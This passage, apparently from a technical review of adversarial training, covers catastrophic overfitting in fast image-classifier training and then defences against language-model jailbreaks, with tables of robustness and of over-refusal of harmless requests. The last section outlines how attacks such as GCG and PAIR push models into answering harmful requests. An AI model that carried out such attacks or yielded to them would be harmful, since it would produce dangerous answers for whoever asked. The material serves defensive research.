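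*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) looks instead at the features that a network uses. Cross-class features, such as wheels for cars and trucks, help to identify more than one class. The experiment compared the features used for each class at epoch 10, at the most robust checkpoint and after the collapse. The similarity score between classes fell to 2.1 after the collapse, and the paper concludes that the network had almost completely forgotten its cross-class features. Comparing these three points in training cannot show whether the forgetting caused the collapse or resulted from it.

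Another possible explanation is that training on certain FGSM examples bends the loss surface further. These examples, called abnormal adversarial examples, have a lower loss than the original image, so the attack has made them easier to classify. They become more common during a collapse. However, *SORA* tracked several indicators through one collapse and found that gradient alignment began to fall around batch 3775, before the share of abnormal examples changed. Accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged only around batch 3825. Abnormal examples are therefore more likely an early result of the bending than its original cause.

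Pan also checked the order in which 1,000 validation images lost their robustness. Of the images that were robust at first, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. Images with smaller margins tended to fail earlier, and the order was partly similar in a separate training run (rank correlation 0.48). These results do not explain why the collapse begins.

### One-step DeepFool collapses too

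Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained a network with one step of DeepFool under the ℓ∞ norm, so the step length varied between images. At ε = 8/255, accuracy under PGD began to fall at epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, a much slower collapse than with FGSM.

In the collapsed network, longer steps still did more damage than shorter ones, and no pocket of wrong labels formed along the attack direction. Instead, DeepFool's perturbations became too short to work. FGSM's fixed step length therefore probably explains the pocket and may explain the speed of the collapse, but training can collapse without a fixed step length. Both attacks rely on a single linear estimate, and training can make that estimate wrong.

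Training with more than one attack step can also fail. At ε = 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that free training collapsed to 0% robust accuracy and two-step PGD training averaged only 9.9%, with large differences between runs. An extra step makes collapse less likely at a given radius but does not rule it out.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because the training examples then cover the whole allowed range, instead of changing every pixel by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel changed by exactly ε. This gave 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so covering the whole range is unnecessary.

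They argued that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, because the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance. With the step of 10/255 that Wong and colleagues recommended, the clipped perturbation has the same average ℓ2 length as a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% from a random start, but with a step of 8/255 it reached only 36.4%. All three training runs used early stopping.

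Length cannot fully explain the collapse, though, and the direction of the perturbation clearly matters as well. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli stretched random-start perturbations to the full FGSM length and still avoided collapse at 8/255, as long as the original step was at most 0.75ε. When they left the perturbations unclipped, which makes them longer, robust accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6% and the largest radius without collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255.

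Variety alone does not prevent collapse either. In another test, they computed the gradient at one random point but started the step from a different one. The perturbations stayed equally varied until the collapse, which came earlier when the two points were further apart.

### Remedies and how much time they save

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Wong and colleagues checked accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images and stopped when it collapsed. This raised the final robust accuracy of plain FGSM training from 0% to 38.9% and shortened training from 12.4 to 7.9 minutes. But accuracy on unmodified images was only 71.1%, compared with 85.3% for training from a random start, because the network had not finished learning. A regular check adds fairly little computation, since ten PGD steps on 1,000 validation images take about a tenth as many gradient computations as one epoch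 of FGSM training on CIFAR-10.

GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. This directly discourages the bending, but training takes about three times as long as FGSM training because the optimiser has to differentiate a gradient. At 8/255, GradAlign reached 47.6% robust accuracy, compared with 45.1% for FGSM from a random start and 50.0% for ten-step PGD. Two-step PGD did better than GradAlign, at 48.4%, with only about one and a half times the computation of FGSM training. GradAlign is worth the extra time mainly at larger radii, where two-step PGD can collapse.

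ELLE is a local-linearity penalty that takes less compute than penalties that differentiate a gradient. It compares the loss at a point between two perturbed images with the value that a straight line between their losses would predict.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simplifies GradAlign by aligning the network's logits instead of its gradients, which halves the training time and gives better results. It then removes the alignment altogether and keeps only the noise added to the image. N-FGSM uses a similar idea. It starts from noise with a range wider than ε, takes an FGSM step and leaves the result unclipped, which adds almost no computation.

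Adaptive methods change the step length when the loss surface bends. SSAT tries several fractions of the FGSM step and uses the smallest one that fools the network. The method in *SORA* instead estimates a good step length from two gradients that training already computes:

α = 0.02 / (1 − r), up to a maximum of 2ε

Here r is the slope of the loss after the step divided by its slope before the step, both measured in the direction of the step and averaged over recent batches. If the loss is linear, r = 1 and the method takes the maximum step. The step shrinks to about 10/255 if the slope has halved, and to about 5/255 if it has fallen to zero. The method then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and this length.

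In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained networks with more than twenty methods for 100 epochs each, using the same settings and three runs per method. On CIFAR-10, PGD training took 7,027 seconds and plain FGSM training took 1,996, a saving of 5,031 seconds. The table shows how much of that saving each method keeps, and gives the same calculation for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

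| Training | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | Saving kept | Tiny-ImageNet robust accuracy | Saving kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 100% | 14.9% | 100% |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.1% | 102% | 16.3% | 100% |
| ZeroGrad | 45.9% | 101% | 18.2% | 99% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 101% | 18.8% | 100% |
| SSAT | 38.3% | 98% | 11.9% | 93% |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 81% | 18.8% | 45% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 28% | 17.9% | none |
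| LIET | 50.0% | 88% | 19.9% | 84% |
| PGD | 50.5% | 0% | 19.8% | 0% |

N-FGSM has almost the same robust accuracy as GradAlign on CIFAR-10 and keeps the full time saving. Values slightly above 100% probably reflect small timing variations. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 26% longer than PGD training and produced a less robust network. LIET came within half a point of PGD training on both datasets and kept most of the time saving, though Pan also helped develop LIET.

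The table understates how often training collapses, because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under ten-step PGD. The plain FGSM result therefore reflects early stopping. This selection did not protect ELLE on CIFAR-10, where its three runs had a standard deviation of 25 points under AutoAttack. That spread would fit two robust networks and one that failed almost completely. ELLE averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD, so gradient masking probably prevented PGD from exposing the failure.

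### Larger radii, longer runs and other datasets

In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at radii as large as 24/255 and 32/255. At 16/255, it reached 28.9% robust accuracy, compared with 33.2% for ten-step PGD and 0% for FGSM with or without a random start. GradAlign also avoided collapse in training runs of up to 200 epochs. Robust accuracy still fell slightly after epoch 30, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute to robust overfitting, a problem GradAlign does not prevent.

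The main results from 2025 and 2026 are at 8/255, so they give little evidence about whether newer, faster methods would work at twice that radius. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) presents an FGSM variant that adapts the attack's norm using the size of the gradient and needs no random noise. Training with it did not collapse in any tested configuration at 8/255 over 30 epochs. It takes 1.02 times as long as FGSM training, which would keep about 99% of the time saving on CIFAR-10. A version with a noisy start and an extra consistency term reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the 1.02 figure may not include those additions.

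Pan found 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs among the longer runs at 8/255 in the benchmark's released training logs. Pan's remedy monitors validation accuracy under ten-step PGD and resets the weights to their running average when accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined it with a strong one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs without the resets. With the resets, none of four 100-epoch runs collapsed, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.5%. Training took 1.05 hours, which keeps about two thirds of the time saved by using a one-step attack.

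Four runs are too few to establish that the method is reliable. Pan notes that the result is statistically compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%. The method is also sensitive to the timing of the reset. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final robust accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later and led to 7.9%. Resets failed with plain FGSM training because the averaged weights eventually lost their robustness too.

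Changing the dataset can cause a collapse even when the radius stays the same. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, N-FGSM's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.9% at 8/255. The adaptive method in *SORA* reached 35.5% with the settings it used on other datasets. Without the adaptive step length, the *SORA* method's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random variation in step length between pixels barely changed the result, so adapting the step length mattered much more.

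Results on ImageNet are also hard to predict from CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM. At 6/255, training from a random start collapsed after three epochs, but plain FGSM training did not. This is the opposite of the usual pattern on CIFAR-10, but it may be due to chance because they did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds.

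## Training on examples close to the decision boundary

PGD training uses the most damaging example it can find within a fixed radius. Minimum-distortion attacks allow training on the nearest adversarial example instead, whose distance varies from image to image. The DDN, boundary projection (BP) and SuperDeepFool papers all report that networks trained this way are more robust than those trained with earlier methods. Much of the reported gain comes from unequal comparisons. When PGD training also uses the ℓ2 norm, the two approaches give almost the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

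### The nearest example and the worst one

Suppose the training radius is 1 and an image lies 0.3 from the decision boundary. PGD usually moves the image about as far as the radius allows, so the network trains on a point well inside another class's region, even though the nearest adversarial example is only 0.3 away. If an image lies 2 from the boundary, PGD stops at 1, where the network still classifies the image correctly, and the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 2.

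Both choices can push the boundary away from the image. PGD training lowers the highest loss within the radius, so if it succeeds completely, no point inside the radius is misclassified. Training on the nearest example corrects the network where the boundary is closest to the image. Rony and colleagues offer this as an intuition for DDN training and acknowledge that it lacks the theoretical guarantees of PGD training. They add that PGD training only approximates the worst case in practice, so the two methods need to be compared experimentally.

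### The margin argument

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives a more formal argument for training on the nearest example. MMA stands for max-margin adversarial, where the margin is the distance d from an image to the decision boundary. "Margin" can also mean the correct class's score minus the highest other score, which we call the lead to avoid confusion.

Consider a straight line from the image towards the boundary, and let the lead at distance t be 2 − t. The boundary is then at t = 2. Suppose training uses a fixed radius of 4, where the lead is −2. Two different weight updates could both improve the lead there to −1:

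- The lead becomes 3 − t, and the boundary moves out to 3.
- The lead becomes 0.6 − 0.4t, and the boundary moves in to 1.5.

Training at a distance of 4 does not distinguish between these updates, but training at the boundary does, because at t = 2 the first raises the lead from 0 to 1 and the second lowers it to −0.2.

Ding and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the training radius equals d, an update that lowers the highest loss within the radius also increases d. If the radius is smaller than d, the update raises a lower bound on d, which is still useful. If the radius is larger than d, the update raises only an upper bound on d, so the boundary may move closer.

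For a smooth network with a single nearest boundary point, their formula for the ℓ2 norm amounts to

change in d ≈ (change in the lead at the nearest boundary point) / (length of the lead's gradient there)

In the earlier linear example, the score was x1 + 7·x2 − 10 and its gradient had length √50. Changing the constant to −11 raises the lead at the old boundary point by 1 and moves the boundary 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 further from the origin. For networks that are not smooth, which include most real ones, Ding and colleagues prove only that some change to the weights both lowers the loss at the nearest point and increases d. The argument also assumes that the attack finds the nearest point, which no practical attack guarantees.

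### How MMA training works

MMA training handles each batch as follows:

1. Train in the ordinary way on images that the network already misclassifies.
2. For every other image, run PGD with the radius set to the distance found on the previous pass through the data.
3. Search along the line from the image through the PGD result for the point where the label changes.
4. Train on that point if it is closer than a limit, d_max. Also train on the original image, with half the weight.

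The limit keeps training from focusing on images that are already far from the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the attack uses 30 queries per image: ten PGD steps at two queries each, plus ten forward passes for the line search. Ordinary ten-step PGD uses 20. MMA training therefore improves the choice of examples but does not save computation.

The original images in line 4 keep the attack effective. Without them, the loss became so flat around the training images that PGD had difficulty finding the boundary. One CIFAR-10 network trained without them had 53.7% robust accuracy under direct PGD attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but 46.3% when Ding and colleagues also attacked it with examples made against other networks. With the original images included, the figures were 50.2% and 47.2%.

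MMA training was much less sensitive to its distance setting than PGD training. PGD training at an ℓ∞ radius of 24/255 failed, reaching only 10.9% accuracy even without an attack. Raising the radius gradually from zero over 50 epochs increased ordinary accuracy to 58.4% and gave 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255. This fits the theory, since a small early radius is less likely to exceed d. MMA training with a limit of 32/255 reached 84.4% ordinary accuracy and 47.2% robust accuracy without a gradual increase.

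PGD training did about as well, though, at a well-chosen radius. Training at 8/255 gave 85.1% ordinary accuracy and 46.5% robust accuracy at that radius. A second MMA run with the 32/255 limit had 46.0% robust accuracy, so the two MMA runs differed by more than MMA and PGD did. MMA did better at larger radii. At 16/255, its two runs had robust accuracies of 18.9% and 18.2%, compared with 12.3% for the PGD network.

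### Friendly adversarial training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, apply a similar idea by stopping PGD early. Their method, friendly adversarial training, looks for the lowest-loss example that the network misclassifies with at least a small amount of confidence. If the attack finds no such example, training uses the highest-loss example, as usual.

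In practice, PGD runs until the network first misclassifies the image and then takes τ more steps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) writes this rule as a formula, which in the notation used here is

number of steps = min(s + τ, K)

Here s is the number of steps needed to change the label, and K is the maximum number of steps. With K = 10 and τ = 1, an image that changes label after three steps needs four gradient computations, while one that never changes label needs all ten. With τ = 0, an image that the network already misclassifies needs none, and the network trains on the original image.

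The method saves more computation when the network is less robust. If half the images resist all ten steps and the others change label after three, the average with τ = 1 is seven steps, which saves 30% of the attack's gradient computations. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the average number of steps rose during training, with small jumps when they cut the learning rate, so the saving is largest at the start. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) lists the method among those that speed up training. As with SuperDeepFool, though, a batch takes as long as its slowest image unless the program drops finished images.

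The main motivation was accuracy rather than speed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that full-strength PGD pushes training images deep into the regions of other classes, where a network cannot fit both the altered images and the ordinary ones nearby. In a small two-class network, 20 PGD steps heavily mixed the internal representations of the two classes, but stopping at the first misclassification kept them mostly separate. In their tests, larger values of τ steadily lowered ordinary accuracy, while robust accuracy levelled off beyond τ = 2.

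The method also worked at larger training radii. On CIFAR-10, standard PGD training of a ResNet-18 broke down above an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.06, or 15/255. On a wide ResNet, friendly training at 16/255 gave 87.0% ordinary accuracy and 49.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 under 20-step PGD. The published figures for Mądry and colleagues' training were 87.3% and 45.8%, but that training used half the radius.

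Early stopping had a smaller effect on TRADES, which trains on the original images and adds a penalty when the network's outputs change under attack. Stopping the attack early raised ordinary accuracy from 84.9% to 86.6% and lowered robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.6% to 56.0%. Doubling the training radius reversed both changes, giving 84.4% ordinary accuracy and 57.1% robust accuracy. Under an ℓ∞ attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, all three networks had robust accuracy between 54.3% and 54.5%. Early stopping thus kept TRADES's robustness with less computation, but did not clearly increase robustness.

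### DDN training and the choice of norm

Rony and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned it for 30 epochs on adversarial examples from a 100-step DDN attack. They scaled any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm above 1 down to 1. At an ℓ2 distortion of 0.5, the network had 67.6% robust accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the network that Mądry and colleagues had released. At a distortion of 1, it had 39.9%, compared with 24.4%. Its accuracy on unmodified images was also slightly higher, at 89.0% compared with 87.3%.

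This comparison is unfair to PGD training because Mądry and colleagues had trained their network for the ℓ∞ norm at a radius of 8/255, which limits the change in each pixel value to 8 brightness levels. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 can alter a single value by 127 levels, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 levels if spread evenly, so their training covered some ℓ2 attacks but not the more concentrated ones. The MNIST comparison has the same flaw. DDN training reached 87.2% at a distortion of 1.5, against 67.3% for a network trained with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3.

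Ding and colleagues provide a better comparison on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with ℓ2 PGD and MMA, then tested them alongside Rony and colleagues' released network, using many PGD runs and examples made against other networks:

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 distortion 0.5 | ℓ2 distortion 1 | ℓ2 distortion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, radius 0.5 | 89.1% | 65.6% | 33.2% | 11.3% |
| PGD, radius 1 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 46.1% | 26.1% |
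| PGD, radius 2.5 | 65.2% | 55.6% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| MMA, limit 1 | 88.0% | 66.2% | 37.8% | 15.6% |
| MMA, limit 2 | 84.2% | 65.9% | 45.7% | 27.4% |
| DDN, limit 1 | 89.1% | 66.5% | 39.0% | 16.6% |

At this distortion, DDN training no longer has the 11.5-point lead it had at 0.5. It is 0.9 points ahead of PGD training with a radius of 0.5 and 0.2 points behind PGD training with a radius of 1, even though the DDN network is wider than the others. Gaps this small mean little, because two MMA runs with the same settings differed by 0.6 points.

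Training on the nearest example seems to improve the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness at larger distortions. The DDN network matches the ordinary accuracy of PGD training at a radius of 0.5, and its robust accuracy at a distortion of 1 is 5.8 points higher, though its extra width may account for some of that gain. MMA training is a cleaner comparison because it used the same network as PGD training. With a limit of 1, it reached 88.0% ordinary accuracy and 37.8% robust accuracy at a distortion of 1. Linear interpolation between the first two PGD results gives about 35.6% robust accuracy at the same ordinary accuracy, about two points lower.

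On MNIST, the advantage was clearer. PGD training at a radius of 3 gave 97.1% ordinary accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy at a distortion of 2. MMA training with a limit of 4 gave 98.7% and 74.0%. Robust accuracy was about equal at a distortion of 3, with 38.9% for PGD and 39.3% for MMA.

DDN training does not always use the nearest example, either. If the boundary is more than 1 away, the change is cut to 1 and leaves the image in its original class, much as in PGD training. By the end of training, this applied to about 40% of the test images, the share that still withstood a distortion of 1. When the attack fails, DDN training uses the original image, as Ding and colleagues note, which adds nothing to robustness.

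DDN training also took a lot of computation. Its 200 ordinary epochs and 30 adversarial ones required 200 + 30 × 101 = 3,230 gradient computations per image. Ding and colleagues' PGD training required roughly 1,560, from about 142 passes through the data with ten attack steps each. Starting DDN training from an ordinary network still saved a lot of computation, because using the 100-step attack in all 230 epochs would have required more than 23,000 gradient computations per image.

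### Boundary-projection training

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 20-step versions of DDN and BP, so the attack took about a fifth of the computation it did in the original DDN training. Unlike in the original training, they attacked the whole training set at the end of each epoch and trained on both the original and the attacked images during the next one. The attacked images could therefore be almost an epoch out of date by the time the network trained on them.

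The MNIST networks were trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was fine-tuned for 30 epochs with DDN or BP, while the FGSM network was trained from scratch for 200 epochs. The table gives the results under a 100-step BP attack, where a higher mean distortion and a lower success rate indicate a more robust network.

| Training attack | MNIST mean distortion | MNIST successes within 2 | CIFAR-10 mean distortion | CIFAR-10 successes within 0.7 |
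|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.37 | 91% | 0.30 | 97% |
| FGSM | 1.58 | 73% | 0.24 | 99% |
| DDN | 2.27 | 34% | 0.68 | 58% |
| BP | 2.73 | 26% | 0.69 | 59% |

On MNIST, fooling the BP-trained network took 20% more distortion than fooling the DDN-trained one. With a 100-step DDN attack, the gap was 18%. On CIFAR-10, the two networks were about equally robust, though within a distance of 0.7 the DDN attack fooled the BP-trained network slightly more often (59% against 55%). Zhang and colleagues' statement that BP is the better defence "in most cases", by about 20%, therefore holds on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

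The reliability of the training attack may explain the difference between the datasets. On MNIST, 20-step DDN failed on some images even against the undefended network, and it failed on 71% against the finished DDN-trained network. If failures were as common on the training images, DDN supplied few useful examples late in training. BP succeeded on 95% of images against the finished BP-trained network. On CIFAR-10, both attacks succeeded on nearly every image at 20 steps, and the two defences were equally robust, even though BP's 20-step examples against the undefended network were on average 22% less distorted than DDN's.

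FGSM training barely helped on CIFAR-10. The strongest attack on the undefended network was DDN, with a mean distortion of 0.21, and FGSM training raised this only to 0.24. Catastrophic overfitting could be responsible, but the out-of-date examples and the different training schedule make it hard to tell. FGSM is also designed for the ℓ∞ norm, while the test used ℓ2.

The experiment did not include a network trained in the same way with ℓ2 PGD, so it cannot show whether training on nearby examples is better than training on the worst ones within a radius. Elsewhere in their paper, Zhang and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. Its mean distortion under 100-step DDN was 0.87, higher than the 0.70 of the BP-trained network. The two networks probably differed in size and training, but the result gives no reason to expect BP training to do better than PGD training.

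### SuperDeepFool training

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared SuperDeepFool training with the DDN-trained network that Rony and colleagues had released. They used the same type of wide ResNet and also began with 200 epochs of ordinary training. They then fine-tuned the network for 60 epochs, using at most six iterations of SuperDeepFool per image. The network reached 90.8% accuracy on unperturbed images, about two percentage points more than the DDN-trained one.

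SuperDeepFool was the strongest attack on both networks, and its mean distortion rose from 0.81 to 1.06, a 31% increase. Three other attacks gave increases between 22% and 39%. FMN showed almost no change, but its mean distortion on the DDN-trained network was already 1.47, so it had probably missed the nearest parts of the boundary.

Robust accuracy changed much less. The table gives the results under the ℓ2 version of AutoAttack on 1,000 images:

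| ℓ2 distortion | DDN-trained | SuperDeepFool-trained | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% | 2.2 |

Mean distortion can increase a lot while robust accuracy at a given radius barely improves. Suppose five images lie 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3 from the decision boundary. Their mean distance is 0.7, and three of the five withstand a distortion of 0.5, so robust accuracy at that radius is 60%. If training moves the last three to 0.8, 1.2 and 1.9, the mean rises by 29% to 0.9, but robust accuracy at 0.5 is still 60% because no image has crossed the 0.5 mark.

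If misclassified images count as a distance of zero, the mean distance equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius. Up to a radius of 0.6, the differences in the table and the gain in ordinary accuracy add only about 0.02 to this area, while the mean distortion rose by 0.25. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different attacks, but it suggests that over nine tenths of the improvement is at distortions above 0.6.

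The effect is stronger in Ding and colleagues' PGD networks. Raising the training radius from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the mean distortion under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 0.80 to 1.19, but lowered robust accuracy at radius 0.5 by ten points.

The gain of 0.6 points at 0.5 may be unrepresentative. The SuperDeepFool-trained network loses 11.6 points between 0.4 and 0.5 but only 4.2 between 0.5 and 0.6, while the DDN-trained network declines steadily. With 1,000 images, chance is unlikely to explain such an uneven drop, and one of the figures may be wrong. A straight line between the results at 0.4 and 0.6 would put the SuperDeepFool-trained network's robust accuracy at 0.5 near 72%, so its advantage there could be about four points.

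Even so, we cannot tell from this experiment whether SuperDeepFool's smaller distortions caused the improvement. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues limited changes to the training examples to a length of 2.6, whereas DDN training had limited them to 1. The higher limit let the network train on boundary points that DDN training never reached, which would naturally improve robustness at large distortions. It may also explain the gain against ℓ∞ attacks, from 29.6% to 38.1% at 8/255, since an ℓ∞ change of that size can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74.

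The number of fine-tuning epochs also doubled, from 30 to 60. A higher limit alone would probably have lowered ordinary accuracy, as a larger radius did in Ding and colleagues' PGD training, so the extra epochs or the attack itself likely helped. The experiment did not vary these factors separately.

SuperDeepFool training probably takes more computation than its limit of six iterations suggests, because each iteration contains a full run of DeepFool. On another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, SuperDeepFool averaged 46 gradient computations per image. At that rate, 60 epochs would take about 2,800 gradient computations per image, including the weight updates, compared with about 3,000 for the 30 epochs of DDN training. Each epoch is roughly twice as fast, but the fine-tuning lasts twice as many epochs, so the total is only slightly lower.

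### Does a less distorted example make a better defence?

The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that extra precision in the training attack adds little robustness. MMA training finds the boundary with ten PGD steps and a line search, which is a fairly crude minimum-distortion attack. DDN training used 100 steps and a wider network, with the same limit on distortion, but was only 0.3 points more robust at a distortion of 0.5 and 1.2 points at 1. Training on BP's examples, which are less distorted than DDN's, also did not produce a better CIFAR-10 network.

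Whether the attack succeeds appears to matter more, at least when training uses the unmodified image after a failed attack. That would explain BP's advantage on MNIST. The maximum distortion allowed in training also has a strong effect, and changing it can move the mean distortion and the robust accuracy at 0.5 in opposite directions.

Adapting the distance to each image makes training less dependent on a well-chosen radius, and it gave MMA training slightly better robustness at larger distortions for the same accuracy on clean images. But someone who needs robustness at one known radius can get nearly the same result from ordinary PGD training, with fewer queries per image than MMA training and far fewer attack steps than DDN training.

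None of these experiments compared the same network trained with 20-step and 100-step DDN, keeping the distortion limit and the number of epochs fixed. That comparison would be a direct test if the attack succeeded on nearly every image at both settings, because any difference in robustness would then come from the quality of the examples.

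## Adversarial training of language models with cheaper attacks

Attacks on images can follow a gradient because pixel values can change by small amounts. A language model's input is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. An attack can use the gradient to pick out promising replacements, but it then has to run the model on each one to find out whether it helps. Each run also takes far more computation than in the image experiments, since most of the models below have 2 to 8 billion parameters.

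The attack also has a different goal. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker rewrites or adds to a request until the model complies. The success rate here is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer, usually according to a classifier.

### R2D2: reusing expensive attacks

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) adapted adversarial training to language models with Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). R2D2 trains the model against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that appends a string of tokens to a request and searches for token replacements that make a harmful answer more likely. On a model with 7 billion parameters, GCG takes about 20 minutes per request on an A100 GPU. At that speed, attacking eight requests for each of R2D2's 500 weight updates would take over 1,300 GPU-hours.

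R2D2 avoids most of this by reusing old attacks, an idea from free training. It maintains a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. For each weight update, it draws eight of them, improves each with five more GCG steps against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates, it restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

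GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, which was based on Mistral 7B, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The R2D2-trained model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for the standard chat version of Mistral. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several different attacks.

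### Gradient steps on word embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid the search over text. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. These numbers can change gradually, so an attack can take gradient steps on them as it would on pixels:

δ ← δ + α · sign( ∇ log p(harmful answer | x + δ) )

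Here x is the sequence of embeddings for the request, and δ changes each embedding separately. The ℓ2 length of each change must stay below ε, which was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length for the three 7-billion-parameter models. The attack takes ten steps towards one particular harmful answer, whereas most attacks used in adversarial training on images only push the prediction away from the correct label.

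Their main method, CAT, then updates the weights to reduce

−½ log p(refusal | x + δ) + ½ log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

The first term trains the model to refuse under attack, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third keeps the model useful. R2D2's loss also has three such parts. CAT almost switches off the first two terms once they are low enough, because otherwise they dominate training and the model starts refusing harmless requests. CAT also uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

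A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary examples. It uses the original model, with probabilities p₀, as a reference:

h = log[ p(refusal | x + δ) / p₀(refusal | x) ] − log[ p(harmful answer | x + δ) / p₀(harmful answer | x) ]

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. At this target, the probability ratio of the refusal to the harmful answer for the trained model under attack is e² ≈ 7.4 times the original model's ratio without an attack. Exceeding the target also raises the loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

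### How much computation does this save?

Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 queries for each R2D2 attack and 20 for each of theirs. For the whole training run, they count 165.6 million queries for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. Their headline figure of a 299-fold reduction compares R2D2 with CAPO, and the reduction for CAT would be about 700-fold.

Both ratios are probably too high. The R2D2 count is based on 2,000 weight updates with 32 attacked prompts each, but Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates with eight. Those settings give about 10 million queries, which is 44 times CAT's total and 19 times CAPO's. The timings also suggest that the R2D2 count is too high. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds for one R2D2 update on an A100, so 2,000 updates would take about 870 GPU-hours, nearly seven times what the actual run took.

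In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) used CAT to train Zephyr, another model based on Mistral 7B, in 13 A100-hours, about a tenth of the 128 that R2D2 took. They estimate the cost at $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2.

A faster embedding attack would not reduce CAT's computation much further. Xhonneux and colleagues count 150 forward passes in each update, only 80 of them for the attack and most of the rest for ordinary examples. A faster attack would save more in CAPO, where cutting the attack from ten steps to one would reduce the total number of queries by a factor of four.

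One-step CAPO training on Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for ten-step training, though the one-step model lost slightly more accuracy on general knowledge tests. The comparison used only 40 harmful requests, so the ten-point difference is four requests. The test showed no sign of the collapse that affects one-step training on images, but GCG was the only attack used.

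### Robustness and usefulness

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models and tested each on the same number of requests. The table shows the success rates of GCG and PAIR, the MT-Bench score, and the share of simple harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
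| | CAT | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | None | 25% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |
| | R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 5.74 | 42.5% |
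| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5% | 0% | 6.27 | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 6.04 | 95% |

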